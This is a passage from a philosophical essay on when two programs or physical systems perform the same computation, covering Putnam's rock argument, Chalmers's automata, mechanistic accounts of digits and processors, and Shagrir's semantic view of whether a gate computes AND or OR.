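- The recorded version of the program with 63 questions can look up the first *k* answers together and the rest one at a time. As *k* goes from 1 to 63, the six-question program turns into the one that looks up everything.
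- The names of a program's variables don't matter, but if they grow to the length of *War and Peace*, the computer has to do a great deal of extra work just to tell them apart.

A reasonable person might say that each neighbouring pair of programs in a chain expresses the same algorithm, but that the programs at the two ends express different algorithms. Such judgements of sameness are not transitive. This is a version of the old puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap.

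The appeal to disagreement is the weakest part of this argument. Bergstra and Middelburg (2014) reply in *On Algorithmic Equivalence of Instruction Sequences for Computing Bit String Functions* that people are bound to disagree about a notion that nobody has defined precisely. The chains are stronger evidence, but similar chains exist for "bald" and "the same colour". They show that our judgements of sameness don't form an equivalence relation, but we can still define one by drawing a line, say at ten papers to a stack. However, nothing about sorting makes ten a better place for the line than eleven.

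Another response is to replace sameness with a distance. Blass and colleagues remarked that programs have no natural measure of distance, and Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, proposes one. It uses rules that turn every program into a program for the same function. The complexity of a rule is the length of its shortest description. We may apply several rules in a row to get from one program to another, and the best route is the one whose most complex rule is simplest. The complexity of that rule is the distance between the programs, however many rules the route contains. Two programs for the same function can be as far apart as we like on this measure. It doesn't support our intuitions about the chains, though, because it places the two ends of the exam-sorting chain close together. A rule that recognises the exam-sorting program and adds one to its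 stack size is simple, and using it a thousand times adds no more distance than using it once.

### One buffer, two processes or four

A dispute about a much smaller program shows that proving two versions equivalent may not settle whether they are the same. Lamport (1994), in *Processes are in the Eye of the Beholder*, considers a ring buffer, which stores incoming items in a circle of *N* slots and sends them out in order of arrival. In one version, a receiver process fills the slots and counts the items received, while a sender process running alongside it empties the slots and counts the items sent. The other version has a separate process for each slot, which takes an item in, sends it out, and waits for its next turn.

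The version with a process for each slot has no running totals. Each slot has one bit that flips when an item comes in and another that flips when an item goes out. With four slots, the incoming bits start at 0000 and go through 1000, 1100, 1110, 1111, 0111 and so on, and the pattern always shows which slot is next. Lamport proves the two versions equivalent in a logic that treats the running totals and bits as hidden. He concludes that the number of processes depends only on how we write the algorithm down, just as we can write four as 2 + 2 or as 1 + 1 + 1 + 1.

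Gurevich and Huggins, in *Equivalence Is In The Eye Of The Beholder*, give their own proof that the two versions run in lock step, with each move of one matching a move of the other. The states don't match one to one, because the running totals grow without limit while the bits repeat. They therefore treat states of the two-process version as equivalent when the number of items sent differs by a multiple of 2*N* and everything else that matters is the same. Similarly, several states of one parity checker correspond to a single state of the other.

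Gurevich and Huggins then list differences between the versions. Unlike the bits, the running totals will eventually exceed a computer's memory. In the two-process version, the sender and receiver share the slots and each has its own channel. In the other version, each process has its own slot and all of them share the channels. With four slots, the processes share six memory locations in the two-process version and eight in the other, so someone paying for shared memory would have a reason to prefer the two-process version. These differences don't refute Lamport's theorem, which concerns what remains after we hide the counters and bits, but they do mean that we can't use the theorem to decide whether we should hide them. Gurevich and Huggins conclude that no notion of equivalence is best for every purpose.

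### Definitions of an algorithm

Several people have nevertheless defined algorithms formally. Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, defines an algorithm as a set of programs that are "essentially" the same, much as mathematicians define a rational number as a set of equivalent pairs of integers, so that 3/5 and 6/10 are the same number. His programs build functions on the natural numbers from very simple functions. He lists changes that preserve the algorithm, such as reversing the order of two unrelated processes or splitting a loop that does two unrelated jobs into two loops. The resulting set of algorithms has a mathematical structure that the set of programs lacks.

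Yanofsky says that whether two programs are essentially the same is a subjective decision and that other people may prefer other lists. His later book *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017) adds that each answer gives a different category of algorithms. Blass and colleagues could therefore quote an earlier draft of his definition to support their own view.

Bergstra and Middelburg also aim for a reasonable approximation. Their programs read and set one-bit registers and can jump forwards but not back. Two programs express the same algorithm if they behave the same way, or if we can turn one into the other by renumbering the internal registers, exchanging 0 and 1 in every use of an internal register, or swapping neighbouring instructions whose order makes no difference. Equivalent programs compute the same function in the same number of steps. The exchange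 of 0 and 1 doesn't apply to input and output registers, so it doesn't make a program for AND equivalent to one for OR.

Bergstra and Middelburg also considered and rejected a looser relation, which compares only what programs do on the inputs they can actually receive. Suppose a program checks whether its input satisfies a certain logical formula, and outputs 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A second program makes the same check but always outputs 0. If no input satisfies the formula, the two programs take the same steps on every input. Bergstra and Middelburg find it inconceivable that anyone would call the programs the same algorithm, because an algorithm can provide for cases that never arise. If they are right, a system's sequence of states is not enough to identify its algorithm, even if we know that sequence for every possible input.

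The logician Yiannis Moschovakis starts from recursive definitions instead of programs. For him, merge sort is roughly the rule that to sort a list of two or more items, you sort each half and merge the results. He models such a definition as a mathematical object called a recursor, and treats the machines that carry it out as implementations. Bergstra and Middelburg summarise his view as the claim that algorithms are classes of isomorphic systems of this kind. This defines sameness precisely, but the result depends on which operations a definition may take for granted. A definition that takes merging as given has a different structure from one that spells out how to merge.

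Abstract state machines make the same dependence explicit. Gurevich proved that every step-by-step procedure that meets a few general conditions has an abstract state machine with exactly the same states, starting states and transitions. Blass and colleagues call two procedures that agree in these respects behaviourally equivalent. This is an equivalence relation, but it is so strict that even renaming a variable breaks it. We could fix that by requiring only isomorphism.

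### Fixing the level of abstraction

The computer scientist Udi Boker suggested to Blass and colleagues that behavioural equivalence captures the notion of an algorithm, once we accept that an abstract state machine specifies what each step achieves but not how. They replied that people can reasonably regard the division and subtraction versions of Euclid's method as the same algorithm, even though their steps don't match.

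Despite this reply, Boker's suggestion still works as a proposal about how to use the word "algorithm", but it has two significant drawbacks. It counts the exam-sorting programs as different algorithms at every stack size, which keeps the relation transitive but departs from how people talk. It also leaves the question about Euclid's method unanswered until somebody decides whether division is a single step. So Blass and colleagues are right that no single relation serves every purpose.

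Once we fix the level of detail, whether two programs match has a definite answer, and people who choose different levels needn't contradict each other. For example, a computer that divides by repeated subtraction can run the division version of Euclid's method at one level and a subtraction version at a finer level, and both descriptions are true. The AND and OR descriptions of gate G aren't related in this way, because neither is a more detailed version of the other.

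The concession matters more for brains than for programs, because a programmer can say which operations count as single steps, but nobody has done so for a brain. Pylyshyn answered that a mind has a functional architecture, which experiments can discover. If he was right, there is a fact about whether a person and a program add by the same algorithm. If brains instead have no privileged set of basic operations, the two may match at one level of description and differ at another, and strong equivalence will hold only relative to the level we choose.

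## Identity by physical causal structure

Almost any object would implement almost any automaton if implementation required only that the object's physical states, grouped however we like, correspond to the automaton's states and change in step with them. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton (one with a limited number of states).

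### Putnam's rock

Consider an automaton that has no inputs and simply alternates between two states, A and B. As the philosopher David Chalmers (1996) explains in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Putnam's method lets us describe a rock as running this automaton from 12:00 to 12:07:

1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly.
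2. Divide the seven minutes into one-minute periods. Let *s*<sub>1</sub> be the set of total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, *s*<sub>2</sub> the set for the second minute, and so on. No total state belongs to two of these sets, because none recurs.
3. Combine *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>3</sub>, *s*<sub>5</sub> and *s*<sub>7</sub> into one state type, *a*, and combine *s*<sub>2</sub>, *s*<sub>4</sub> and *s*<sub>6</sub> into another, *b*.
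4. Let *a* correspond to A, and *b* to B.

The rock then goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, just as the automaton goes through ABABABA. The method also works for any other automaton without inputs, because we can assign each minute to whichever state the automaton has reached by then.

One objection is that *a* and *b* are not real types of state. Both groupings of the three-level gate put neighbouring voltages together, whereas Putnam's types collect states that may have nothing in common except the minutes in which they occurred. Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection, because he doubts that anyone can draw the objective line it requires between natural and unnatural states.

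Putnam accepted that a rock can't implement an automaton with inputs and outputs, because it lacks the right ones. But he argued that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton that shares them. If he was right, a computer running selection sort also goes through the states of merge sort, once we group its physical states suitably. The criteria based on sequences of states would then distinguish physical systems no more finely than the input-output criterion does.

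### Counterfactuals and separate parts

Chalmers replies that the rock matches only one run of the automaton, while the automaton's rules also cover what would happen in other circumstances. The rock passed from *a* to *b* at 12:03, but if somebody had moved it into the sun then, it might have entered a total state that belongs to neither type. Putnam had argued that the rock's state in one minute determines its state in the next, given the outside influences on it throughout. Chalmers objects that this takes as given the influences during the next minute, which the earlier state doesn't determine.

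The automaton's rules may also cover states that a run never reaches. Suppose it would go from C to D if it started in C, but the run in those seven minutes never includes C. Putnam's method then gives C no physical counterpart. Chalmers therefore requires every rule to have a reliable physical counterpart, so that whenever the system is in a state corresponding to C, however it got there, it moves to one corresponding to D.

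Putnam had dismissed a similar appeal to counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened, because he thought they depend on vague comparisons between possible worlds. Chalmers answers that his condition involves no such comparisons and requires only that the transition happen in all, or nearly all, circumstances, as we expect of a law of nature.

This condition excludes the rock but still admits far too much. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays where it is set. With the dial at 1, let the successive clock states correspond to A, B, A, B and so on. With the dial at 2, let them correspond to C, D, E and whatever follows. Every rule now has a reliable counterpart, even if nobody ever turns the dial. Chalmers concludes that any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton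 without inputs. He thinks the problem is that these automata are far too simple to describe a mind, since they only run through fixed sequences and end in loops.

Adding inputs makes the condition harder to meet, because the system must respond correctly to whatever arrives. But a device can still meet it by keeping a list of all its past inputs. Chalmers compares a machine that always outputs 0 with one that tests whether each number it receives is prime and then outputs 0 regardless. If we give the simple machine a dial and a list of its inputs, we can group its states so that it also implements the prime-testing automaton, even though it has never tested a number. Each list corresponds to the state the prime tester would have reached after those inputs.

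To exclude such cases, Chalmers describes systems with combinatorial state automata. Each state of such an automaton consists of several values, and each value must correspond to a distinct region of the physical system. The rules specify how each value depends on the previous values and the input. They must hold for every combination of values, including those the system would never reach by itself.

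The four-state parity checker shows how this helps. Suppose it stores its state as a two-digit binary number, with each digit in its own region, so that states 0 to 3 are 00, 01, 10 and 11. Whenever a 1 arrives, the right-hand digit flips, and the left-hand digit flips only if the right-hand one had been 1. Now suppose that in an imitation of the checker, each region merely keeps its own list of inputs. We read each region's list as the digit that the real checker would have in that region after those inputs.

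The impostor seems to work in normal use. But if we set its left-hand list to "1, 1" and its right-hand list to "1", each list stands for the digit 1, so the state is 11. Another 1 should change the state to 00, but the left-hand list becomes "1, 1, 1", which still stands for 1 because the real checker is in state 11 after three 1s. The impostor fails because its left-hand region doesn't respond to its right-hand one.

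A system that doesn't really implement the computation could still pass the test if every region recorded the contents of every other region at every step. Chalmers calculates that with three regions, each record would grow to about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times its original length within 100 steps. No such device could exist in practice, but Chalmers considers its possibility a flaw in his definition. He suggests also requiring that a single uniform mechanism underlie each transition, though he doesn't work out the details. He also thinks requiring a distinct region for each value may be too strict, because some computers move a stored value from place to place.

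Chalmers's definition is a good answer to Putnam, but it doesn't determine which function gate G computes. G reliably follows every rule of an AND automaton on one reading of its voltages and every rule of an OR automaton on the other. The three-level gate also reliably follows every rule of the corresponding automaton under each of its two groupings. Chalmers accepts that most systems implement more than one automaton, and holds only that whether a system implements a given automaton is an objective matter. Shagrir argues that on Chalmers's theory and others like it, a single system could implement several complex automata at once. Two systems may therefore share one automaton and differ in another, so we still need to know which automaton matters when deciding whether their computations are the same.

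### Digits and processors

The mechanistic view tries to answer this by looking at how a system's parts work together. A mechanism is a set of parts organised so that their activities produce some phenomenon, as the chambers and valves of a heart pump blood. On Piccinini's account, the parts of a digital computing mechanism are digits and processors. A digit is a physical state, such as a voltage within a certain range, and a processor is a component that systematically turns strings of digits into other strings. The account classifies digits by how processors respond to them and processors by what they do with digits, without requiring either to represent anything.

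In *Computation without Representation*, Piccinini grants that we can interpret digits but denies that the interpretation helps determine which computation a system performs. He distinguishes computations by functions on strings of digits, not functions on the numbers they denote, so he accepts that a binary calculator and a decimal till perform different computations when they add.

Four simple gates make the versions of the mechanistic view easier to compare. Fresco (2021), in *Long-arm functional individuation of computation*, uses a gate with shifted voltages and a hydraulic gate, which runs on water instead of electricity. The last gate in the table has the same voltages as gate G but a different pattern of outputs.

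| Gate | Low range | High range | When the output is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate G | 0.2–0.7 volts | 1.0–1.5 volts | both inputs are high |
| Shifted gate | 2–4 volts | 5–7 volts | both inputs are high |
| Hydraulic gate | 0.1–0.5 litres per second | 1–1.5 litres per second | both inputs are high |
| Mirror gate | 0.2–0.7 volts | 1.0–1.5 volts | at least one input is high |

An engineer who lets the high range mean 1 would call the first three AND gates and the mirror gate an OR gate. On Piccinini's account, gate G performs one computation on two kinds of digit, and AND and OR are two interpretations of it. The shifted gate and the hydraulic gate perform the same computation as G, because Piccinini holds that computation is medium-independent. This means that different physical materials can carry out the same computation, provided they can take on enough distinct states and change between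 them in the right way. (He also appeals to what a system is for, which helps to separate computing mechanisms from other kinds.)

The three-level gate is harder for Piccinini. He says that it implements several computations, and that the context determines which one best explains what the larger system does.

Chirimuuta (2024), in *The case against medium independence*, argues that most signalling in the brain depends on the particular medium that carries it. If so, a medium-independent description of neurons may leave out much of what matters to how they work. But every device depends on its medium in some way. A hydraulic gate depends on how water flows through its pipes, yet an electrical gate can perform the same computation. To show that no other material could carry out a brain's computations, one would have to show that features peculiar to neurons help determine which computation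 they perform, not just how efficiently they perform it.

### Individuation by voltage

Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, starts from Piccinini's digits and processors but ties them more closely to physical properties. He accepts that nothing inside gate G determines whether its logical function is AND or OR, which depends on how someone uses the gate. He still holds that the gate's computation is determinate, because he identifies it with the gate's physical behavior, the pattern of voltages in the table without any 1s or 0s.

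Dewhurst argues that this is enough to tell gate G from the mirror gate. Suppose we connect both gates to the same two wires, one at low voltage and one at high. Gate G gives a low output and the mirror gate gives a high one, so they are different processors, although either could serve as an AND gate in some system.

Dewhurst treats the three-level gate in the same way, as a processor that works with three kinds of digit. We can describe it as an AND or OR gate only if we ignore one of the distinctions it makes. He also compares an adder built from three-level gates with one built from gates that distinguish only two ranges. He says the two adders perform the same algorithm but different computations, because one has three kinds of digit and the other has two.

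This gives a definite answer for every gate, but it counts very few computations as the same. Fresco and colleagues object that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would no longer compute the same function, and neither would two electrical AND gates if one worked between 0 and 10 volts and the other between 50 and 100. Fresco adds that two AND gates from the same factory, in the same phone, would perform different computations if their voltage ranges differed even slightly. He also thinks the proposal conflicts with a common explanation in which different neural structures can support the same cognitive ability because they perform the same computation.

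Dewhurst acknowledges that his argument, taken to its extreme, might imply that no two physical systems are computationally equivalent, and he is unsure how best to respond. He considers accepting this conclusion, though he admits that it could look like a reason to reject the theory. He also considers letting experts decide which physical properties are relevant, so that voltage counts and temperature doesn't. He points out that biologists face a similar problem, since no two hearts are exactly alike, but still classify hearts together.

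He also proposes that the task of transforming digits limits the relevant properties to those the processors can detect. This deals with the two gates in the phone, because the difference between 0.61 volts and 0.60 volts doesn't matter if every component connected to them treats those voltages alike. The proposal doesn't help with the hydraulic gate. No component of an electrical circuit can detect a flow of water, so no shared set of processors could treat the hydraulic gate and an electrical one alike. The gates at 0–10 and 50–100 volts raise the same difficulty, since a circuit built for one range would not work properly with signals from the other.

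Dewhurst could reply that the electrical and hydraulic gates still have something important in common, since people can use both to compute AND. In his terminology, the gates are similar in algorithm or logic, not in computation. The disagreement is therefore partly about words, but on his usage "the same computation" explains much less. A difference in voltage between two computers doesn't affect whether a payroll program will do the same thing on both. If we call Dewhurst's relation computational equivalence, we need another relation to explain nearly everything that engineers and cognitive scientists use computational equivalence to explain.

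### Restoring the equivalence

In *Functional Individuation, Mechanistic Implementation*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo agrees with Dewhurst that AND and OR belong to a further, logical description, but thinks individual voltages are too detailed to determine the computation. He instead identifies the computation by the gate's functional profile, which is how many types of input the gate distinguishes and what it does with each. The physical mechanism explains how a particular device comes to have that profile. Gate G, the shifted gate and the hydraulic gate have different mechanisms but the same profile, so he counts them as performing the same computation.

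On this proposal, two inputs belong to the same type if the whole device responds to them in the same way. Fresco questions whether this gives us an independent way to find the types. We may group 1.0 and 1.5 volts together in gate G because we already think of the gate as computing AND, and then cite the grouping as evidence of what it computes. Coelho Mollo answers that the behaviour we want to explain determines the grouping. Fresco replies that a description of that behaviour, such as giving a certain output only when both inputs exceed a threshold, is just another description of AND.

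Fresco's worry is reasonable, but we may be able to avoid the circularity in many devices. In an actual gate, inputs of 1.0 and 1.5 volts may produce slightly different outputs, so we can call the response uniform only if we have already grouped those outputs together. We can check that grouping by following the outputs into the rest of the circuit. If every later component works equally well with either output voltage, and the machine's final behaviour never depends on which one occurs, we have a reason to group them that doesn't mention AND. However, we could still describe the final behaviour in more or less detail. If a three-level gate is attached to a machine that can move a little or a lot, the choice of detail could determine whether the gate has two types of input or three.

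Fresco also objects that Coelho Mollo separates what a system computes from what explains its behaviour. Scientists have described a neuron in the locust as multiplying to time the insect's escape from an approaching object. On Coelho Mollo's view, "multiplying" belongs to a mathematical description that we add after identifying the computation. He can still say that the description is explanatory, but not that it specifies which computation the neuron performs. This is a problem for anyone who, like Egan, takes the mathematical function to be part of the computational theory.

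Fresco and Miłkowski, in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet*, try to keep Dewhurst's framework but avoid his conclusion. They say that two systems perform the same computation if they have the same number of distinct digits and processing units, and relate input digits to output digits in the same way. Because this test doesn't depend on particular voltages, it counts G, the shifted gate and the hydraulic gate as equivalent, since each is a single unit that uses two digits and follows the same pattern. Within a given circuit, the test distinguishes G from the mirror gate by their input-output relations, and the three-level gate from both by its number of digits.

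The three facts don't determine whether G computes AND or OR. Fresco and Miłkowski say that this depends at least partly on how the surrounding system uses the gate. Comparing gates across materials also requires us to match high flow with high voltage. Otherwise, the hydraulic gate fits the mirror gate as well as it fits G, and we can no longer distinguish AND from OR.

The philosopher Henry Schiller has defended a strict test on which two components are equivalent only if we can swap them and the rest of the system works as before without any adjustment. A hydraulic gate fails this test as a replacement for an electronic one, since we can't plug a water pipe into an electrical circuit. Fresco and Miłkowski reject the strict test and allow converters between one kind of signal and another. They cite the IBM 709 and the IBM 7090, two computers that had the same logic diagrams although one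 used vacuum tubes and the other transistors. An engineer couldn't exchange a tube for a transistor without further changes, but it would be odd to conclude that the two machines never performed the same computation. Rejecting the strict test seems right, because fitting into the same socket is a practical convenience that depends as much on the surrounding parts as on the component itself.

### Robust mappings

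A test based on functional organisation needs some way to exclude Putnam's groupings, because without one we could find the required digits and processors in a rock. In *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), the engineer Neal Anderson and Piccinini add a condition about information. Kersten (2026), in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, explains that they sort computational descriptions of physical systems into three grades:

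- A weak description maps physical states to computational states, and every computational transition corresponds to a lawful physical one.
- A robust description also requires the physical states to carry the same amount of information about the computation as the computational states do.
- A strong description also requires that an agent could use the system to perform the computation.

A robust description is enough for a system to count as implementing a computation. In *Introductory remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, Anderson and Piccinini call the central condition physical-computational equivalence. It requires the physical states to carry "neither more nor less" information about the unfolding computation than the computational states they correspond to.

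Suppose a device keeps a list of its inputs, and we describe it as a two-state parity checker by grouping together all the lists that contain an odd number of 1s. After it reads 1101, the automaton is in the state Odd, which shows only that the number of 1s was odd. The list also records how many symbols arrived and in what order. The physical state therefore carries more information about the course of the computation than the state Odd does, so the description fails this condition. Kersten says that Anderson and Piccinini use the same condition against a construction based on Chalmers's work, and that they accept the construction as a weak description but not as a robust one.

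The four-state parity checker surely keeps track of parity, although it too carries more information than the two-state automaton, because it distinguishes one 1 from three. The condition need not exclude it, since Anderson and Piccinini can appeal to what they call computational embedding. In a reply to Miłkowski's *Mapping robustly mechanisms out*, they explain that some physical variables may matter to one computation a system performs and not to another. If the four-state checker stores a two-digit binary number, the right-hand digit alone gives the parity. That digit carries out the simpler computation, while both digits together carry out the larger one. The list of inputs can't be treated this way, because no single part of it holds the parity.

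The robust mapping account has much the same implication for gate G as the other mechanistic accounts. Exchanging 0 and 1 doesn't change how the voltages are grouped, so it can't affect how much information they carry. Shagrir lists Anderson and Piccinini, along with Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo, among those who deny that the assignment of 0 and 1 is part of the computation. On this view, G performs one computation, which we can describe as AND or as OR. The shifted gate and the hydraulic gate perform the same computation as G if they map robustly onto the same computational states and transitions, whatever their materials.

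The three-level gate is a better test of the new condition because its descriptions differ in how they group the voltage ranges. If we group the middle range with the low one and call both 0, we lose information about the inputs, since a low output shows that both inputs were low and a middle output shows that at least one was not. Grouping the middle range with the high one also loses information, since a high output shows that both inputs were high. Only the three-valued description keeps all of this information, so the condition appears to favour it. This agrees with Anderson and Piccinini's general claim that arguments for indeterminacy depend on mappings that violate the condition.

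But embedding makes the verdict less certain. If a four-state checker can also count as a two-state one, perhaps the three-level gate performs AND and OR as simpler computations within its three-valued one. Anderson and Piccinini could answer that the checker's right-hand digit is a separate physical variable, whereas the gate has only one output voltage, which we would have to divide in two different ways. Whether the gate performs AND and OR would then depend on what counts as a separate variable. In *Who's afraid of unlimited pancomputationalism*, they reply to Curtis-Trudel that a system may have many legitimate computational descriptions, some covering more of its physical behaviour than others. This makes their theory less restrictive than Dewhurst's, but "which computation does this system perform?" may then have several correct answers even after we rule out the arbitrary ones.

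It is debatable whether the robust mapping account is still mechanistic. Kersten asks whether it makes Piccinini's earlier account obsolete, and Miłkowski finds it puzzling that the book returns to mechanisms when it discusses the mind. Anderson and Piccinini reply that their condition can be added to a mechanistic account, and that requiring distinct physical states for each value of each variable is essentially a mechanistic constraint. Miłkowski points out that the robust mapping account combines equally well with Shagrir's semantic view. A robust mapping would then exclude the rock and limit the acceptable groupings, and what the states represent would determine whether gate G computes AND or OR.

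## Identity by what the states represent

If a gate's functional organisation doesn't determine whether it computes AND or OR, the meaning of its signals might. An engineer who finds an unlabelled gate in an old machine will probably ask what a high voltage represents. According to the semantic view, what the voltage represents helps determine which computation the gate performs, and the same is true of the states of a brain.

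### Two claims about representation

The philosopher Jerry Fodor coined the slogan "no computation without representation". Shagrir explains that it distinguishes systems that compute from systems whose behavior merely fits a function. The planets' motions fit mathematical functions, but the planets don't compute those functions because their states don't represent anything. An adding machine computes because it contains and processes representations.

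The semantic view instead concerns which computation a system performs, and Fodor rejected it. He distinguished computations by their syntax, the formal properties of symbols, such as shape, that a machine can respond to regardless of what the symbols mean. On his view, an adding machine needs representations to compute at all, but we can identify its computation without knowing what they represent.

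One can also hold the semantic view and reject the slogan. Shagrir attributes roughly this position to the philosopher Tyler Burge, who thinks content helps to distinguish the computations in minds but allows that some other systems compute without representing anything. Shagrir himself accepts both the semantic view and the slogan. He argues that if content always helps to fix the computation, then every computation must have some content.

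In *Computation, individuation, and the received view on representation*, Sprevak (2010) also argues that computation must involve representational content, but he allows any type of content, even very thin content. According to Dewhurst, Sprevak's example of a gate like G requires only that 5 volts represent 1 or represent 0. Egan could accept much of this, since she already includes numbers and truth values in a computational theory. She disagrees with Shagrir, who thinks worldly content can determine which mathematical function a system computes.

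The philosopher Christopher Peacocke defends the role of content by considering what psychologists want to explain. They ask, for example, how people see the distance to a cup, which is a question about what visual states represent. Egan's *In defense of narrow mindedness* reports Peacocke's charge that a non-semantic view of computation is contradictory, because it tries to explain such facts by processes that don't respond to meaning. Egan answers that we can mention the environment when we describe what needs explaining and still identify the inner states by narrow facts alone. In *Computation as Involving Content*, Peacocke (1999) replied that only explanations involving content can answer certain "how" questions.

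Even if Peacocke is right, content could belong in the explanation without determining which computation it is. To explain how a key opens a door, we have to mention the lock, but the key would have the same shape if someone replaced the lock.

### Shagrir's master argument

Shagrir's main argument for the semantic view, which he calls the master argument, starts from gates like the three-level one:

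1. A physical system can implement several automata at the same time.
2. When we classify systems by the computations they perform, we may count one of these automata in one context and a different one in another.
3. So something must determine which automaton counts in a given context.
4. What determines this is, at least in part, what the system's states represent.

He concludes that what a system's states represent helps to fix which computation it performs.

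Shagrir treats implementation as objective and independent of meaning. The three-level gate implements both AND and OR, whatever anyone does with it, and meaning matters only when we ask which of them is the gate's computation. This claim is much weaker than Putnam's, because Shagrir doesn't say that every object implements every automaton. Still, given an automaton with any number of two-valued gates, an engineer could build a device from three-level gates that implements both that automaton and a different one with just as many gates.

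Shagrir's *Content, Computation and Externalism* (2001) adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Martin Davies to show that context matters. A part of the human visual system, "visex", works out depth from slight differences between the two eyes' images. Some remote creatures have a physically identical part, "audex", that works out a property of sounds in their auditory system. Suppose that this part implements two automata, and that seeing depth depends on one and hearing the sounds on the other. Shagrir says that a theory of vision would describe visex only by the automaton that underlies seeing depth, and a theory of hearing would describe audex only by the other.

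He also imagines two people, Mary and Paul, who see depth using the same automaton. One of Mary's neurons responds at three levels instead of two, so her visex implements an extra automaton that Paul's doesn't. It seems right that a theory of vision would still give both the same computational description.

The last premise is that content determines the choice of automaton. Suppose that low and middle voltages in the three-level gate represent apples and high voltages represent oranges. Low and middle voltages then count as the same state, and the gate computes AND if we let the high state be 1. If middle voltages represent oranges instead, they count as the same state as high voltages, and the gate computes OR. In a larger device, the inputs and outputs may have the same content under both descriptions. Then only the content of the states between input and output can determine which description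 applies.

What the states represent tells us how to group voltages but not which group is 1. Gate G has only two voltage ranges, so even if we know that low means apples and high means oranges, we can describe the gate equally well as AND or OR. To decide between them, Shagrir has to say more about how content bears on truth values, as he does in his exchange with Egan.

### Which premises the critics deny

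*In defense of the semantic view of computation* (Shagrir, 2018) answers critics who accept that one system can implement several automata. Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo deny that classifying computations involves choosing among these automata, because both identify the three-level gate's computation with its more basic, three-valued pattern.

Shagrir replies that this distinguishes computations that should count as the same. Suppose a factory makes sensors that all work by implementing the same automaton, and its engineers discover that some have parts that respond to an extra voltage level. Those sensors have a different basic structure, so on Dewhurst's and Coelho Mollo's accounts they perform a different computation, even though every sensor still does its job in the same way. Coelho Mollo accepts this result because the extra level lets a device carry out more functions. But a sensor's possible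 uses in other machines don't seem relevant to how it does its present job.

Dewhurst suggested that experts could decide which properties are relevant. Shagrir compares these experts to a physicist who treats a metal bar and a wooden bar as equivalent because only their temperature matters. The physicist can do this because each bar has many physical properties to choose from. If a sensor's only computational property is its basic structure, experts have nothing to choose between. If it also has simpler computational properties, such as implementing AND, experts can pick whichever is relevant to the sensor's task, but that is the second premise. I see no obvious way out of this dilemma for Dewhurst's proposal as it stands.

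The third premise can also be doubted, because perhaps nothing determines which automaton counts. Fresco and colleagues hold that the function a physical system computes is often indeterminate. Shagrir partly agrees. He says that a system's computational identity is "truly" indeterminate when the states that would have to settle it have no content at all.

Piccinini denies the fourth premise. He grants that facts outside a system may help to select the automaton, but thinks the system's functional interactions with its surroundings are enough, without appeal to content. Shagrir answers with a case in which interactions and content select different automata. Low outputs of a three-level gate represent apples, middle and high outputs represent oranges, and an arm attached to the gate moves only when the output is high. Grouping the outputs by the arm's movements puts middle with low, which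 gives AND, while grouping them by content puts middle with high, which gives OR. Shagrir is right that we need OR to explain how the device tells apples from oranges, but he allows that AND may explain the arm's movements. The example therefore supports the semantic view only if we want to explain how the device distinguishes the fruits.

### Chess, war and coloured lights

A common objection is that we can change what a program's states represent without changing the computation. In Fodor's example, the same program could play a game of chess or simulate the Six-Day War. The machine would go through the same steps either way, but a symbol that stood for a knight in the game might stand for a tank division in the war.

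*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) gives a similar example from the computer scientist Mark Bishop. A program that plays chess against a human opponent also controls a strip of coloured lights in an art installation. Each square of the board corresponds to a lamp, and the piece on the square determines the lamp's colour. The paper concludes that the purpose of a computation depends entirely on its social use. But the same computation could have two purposes, just as a hammer is the same tool whether it drives nails or cracks nuts.

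Shagrir agrees that most changes of content don't change the computation. An adder performs the same computation whether its 0s and 1s stand for numbers or for coloured hats. On his view, the computation depends on which physical states share a content. The chess program and the war program therefore perform the same computation as long as the same physical states share a content in both uses. If the artist gave knights and bishops the same colour, outputs that differ in the chess game would count as the same for the lights, and Shagrir would have a reason to distinguish the computations.

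This puts him between Burge, who thinks a difference in content can make a computational difference even when the syntax is the same, and Egan, who thinks worldly content never does. His position answers the objection well, but it gives content a fairly small role. Apples and oranges matter only because they differ from each other, so any non-semantic fact that sorted the voltages in the same way would serve just as well.

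The semantic view can be narrow or wide, depending on what gives the states their content. If visual states represent depth partly because of how they relate to the creature's surroundings, then moving visex into an auditory system could change its computation without changing anything inside it. Dewhurst instead thinks that physically identical systems always perform the same computation, and that if cognition depends on the environment, it does so for some other reason.

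### Sensitivity and individuation

A calculator's circuits would respond to voltages in the same way whatever the voltages meant. Some philosophers conclude that meaning can't help determine which computation the calculator performs.

Shagrir accepts that computation is insensitive to content but rejects the conclusion that content plays no part in individuating it. We can classify a process by features it does not respond to, and we often do so outside computing. A coin press stamps a metal disc in the same way whether or not a government has authorised the minting, but the authorisation determines whether the disc is money.

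He adds that the objection depends on our having already grouped the voltages into computational states. Giving those states new meanings won't alter the steps between them. But if we start with the voltages, new meanings can change which of them count as the same state. The circuit behaves as before, and only the automaton we use to describe it changes.

### The threat of circularity

Suppose a theory says that a brain state represents pressure because of the part it plays in a computation. If we also identify the computation partly by what its states represent, the theory explains representation in terms of representation. Piccinini, whom Shagrir quotes, argues that the semantic view makes every theory of this kind circular.

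This matters because many philosophers have hoped that computation would help give a naturalistic account of the mind, one that doesn't take minds or meanings for granted. It matters less for laptops, whose designers and users can supply the meanings.

Shagrir answers that a theory can appeal to computation and still be naturalistic if it also explains the content of the computational states in non-semantic terms. For example, a state might represent pressure because pressure normally causes it. Computation plays no part in that explanation, so the theory is not circular. The objection therefore applies to theories on which computational role alone gives a state its content, but not to theories that rely on causes or evolutionary history.

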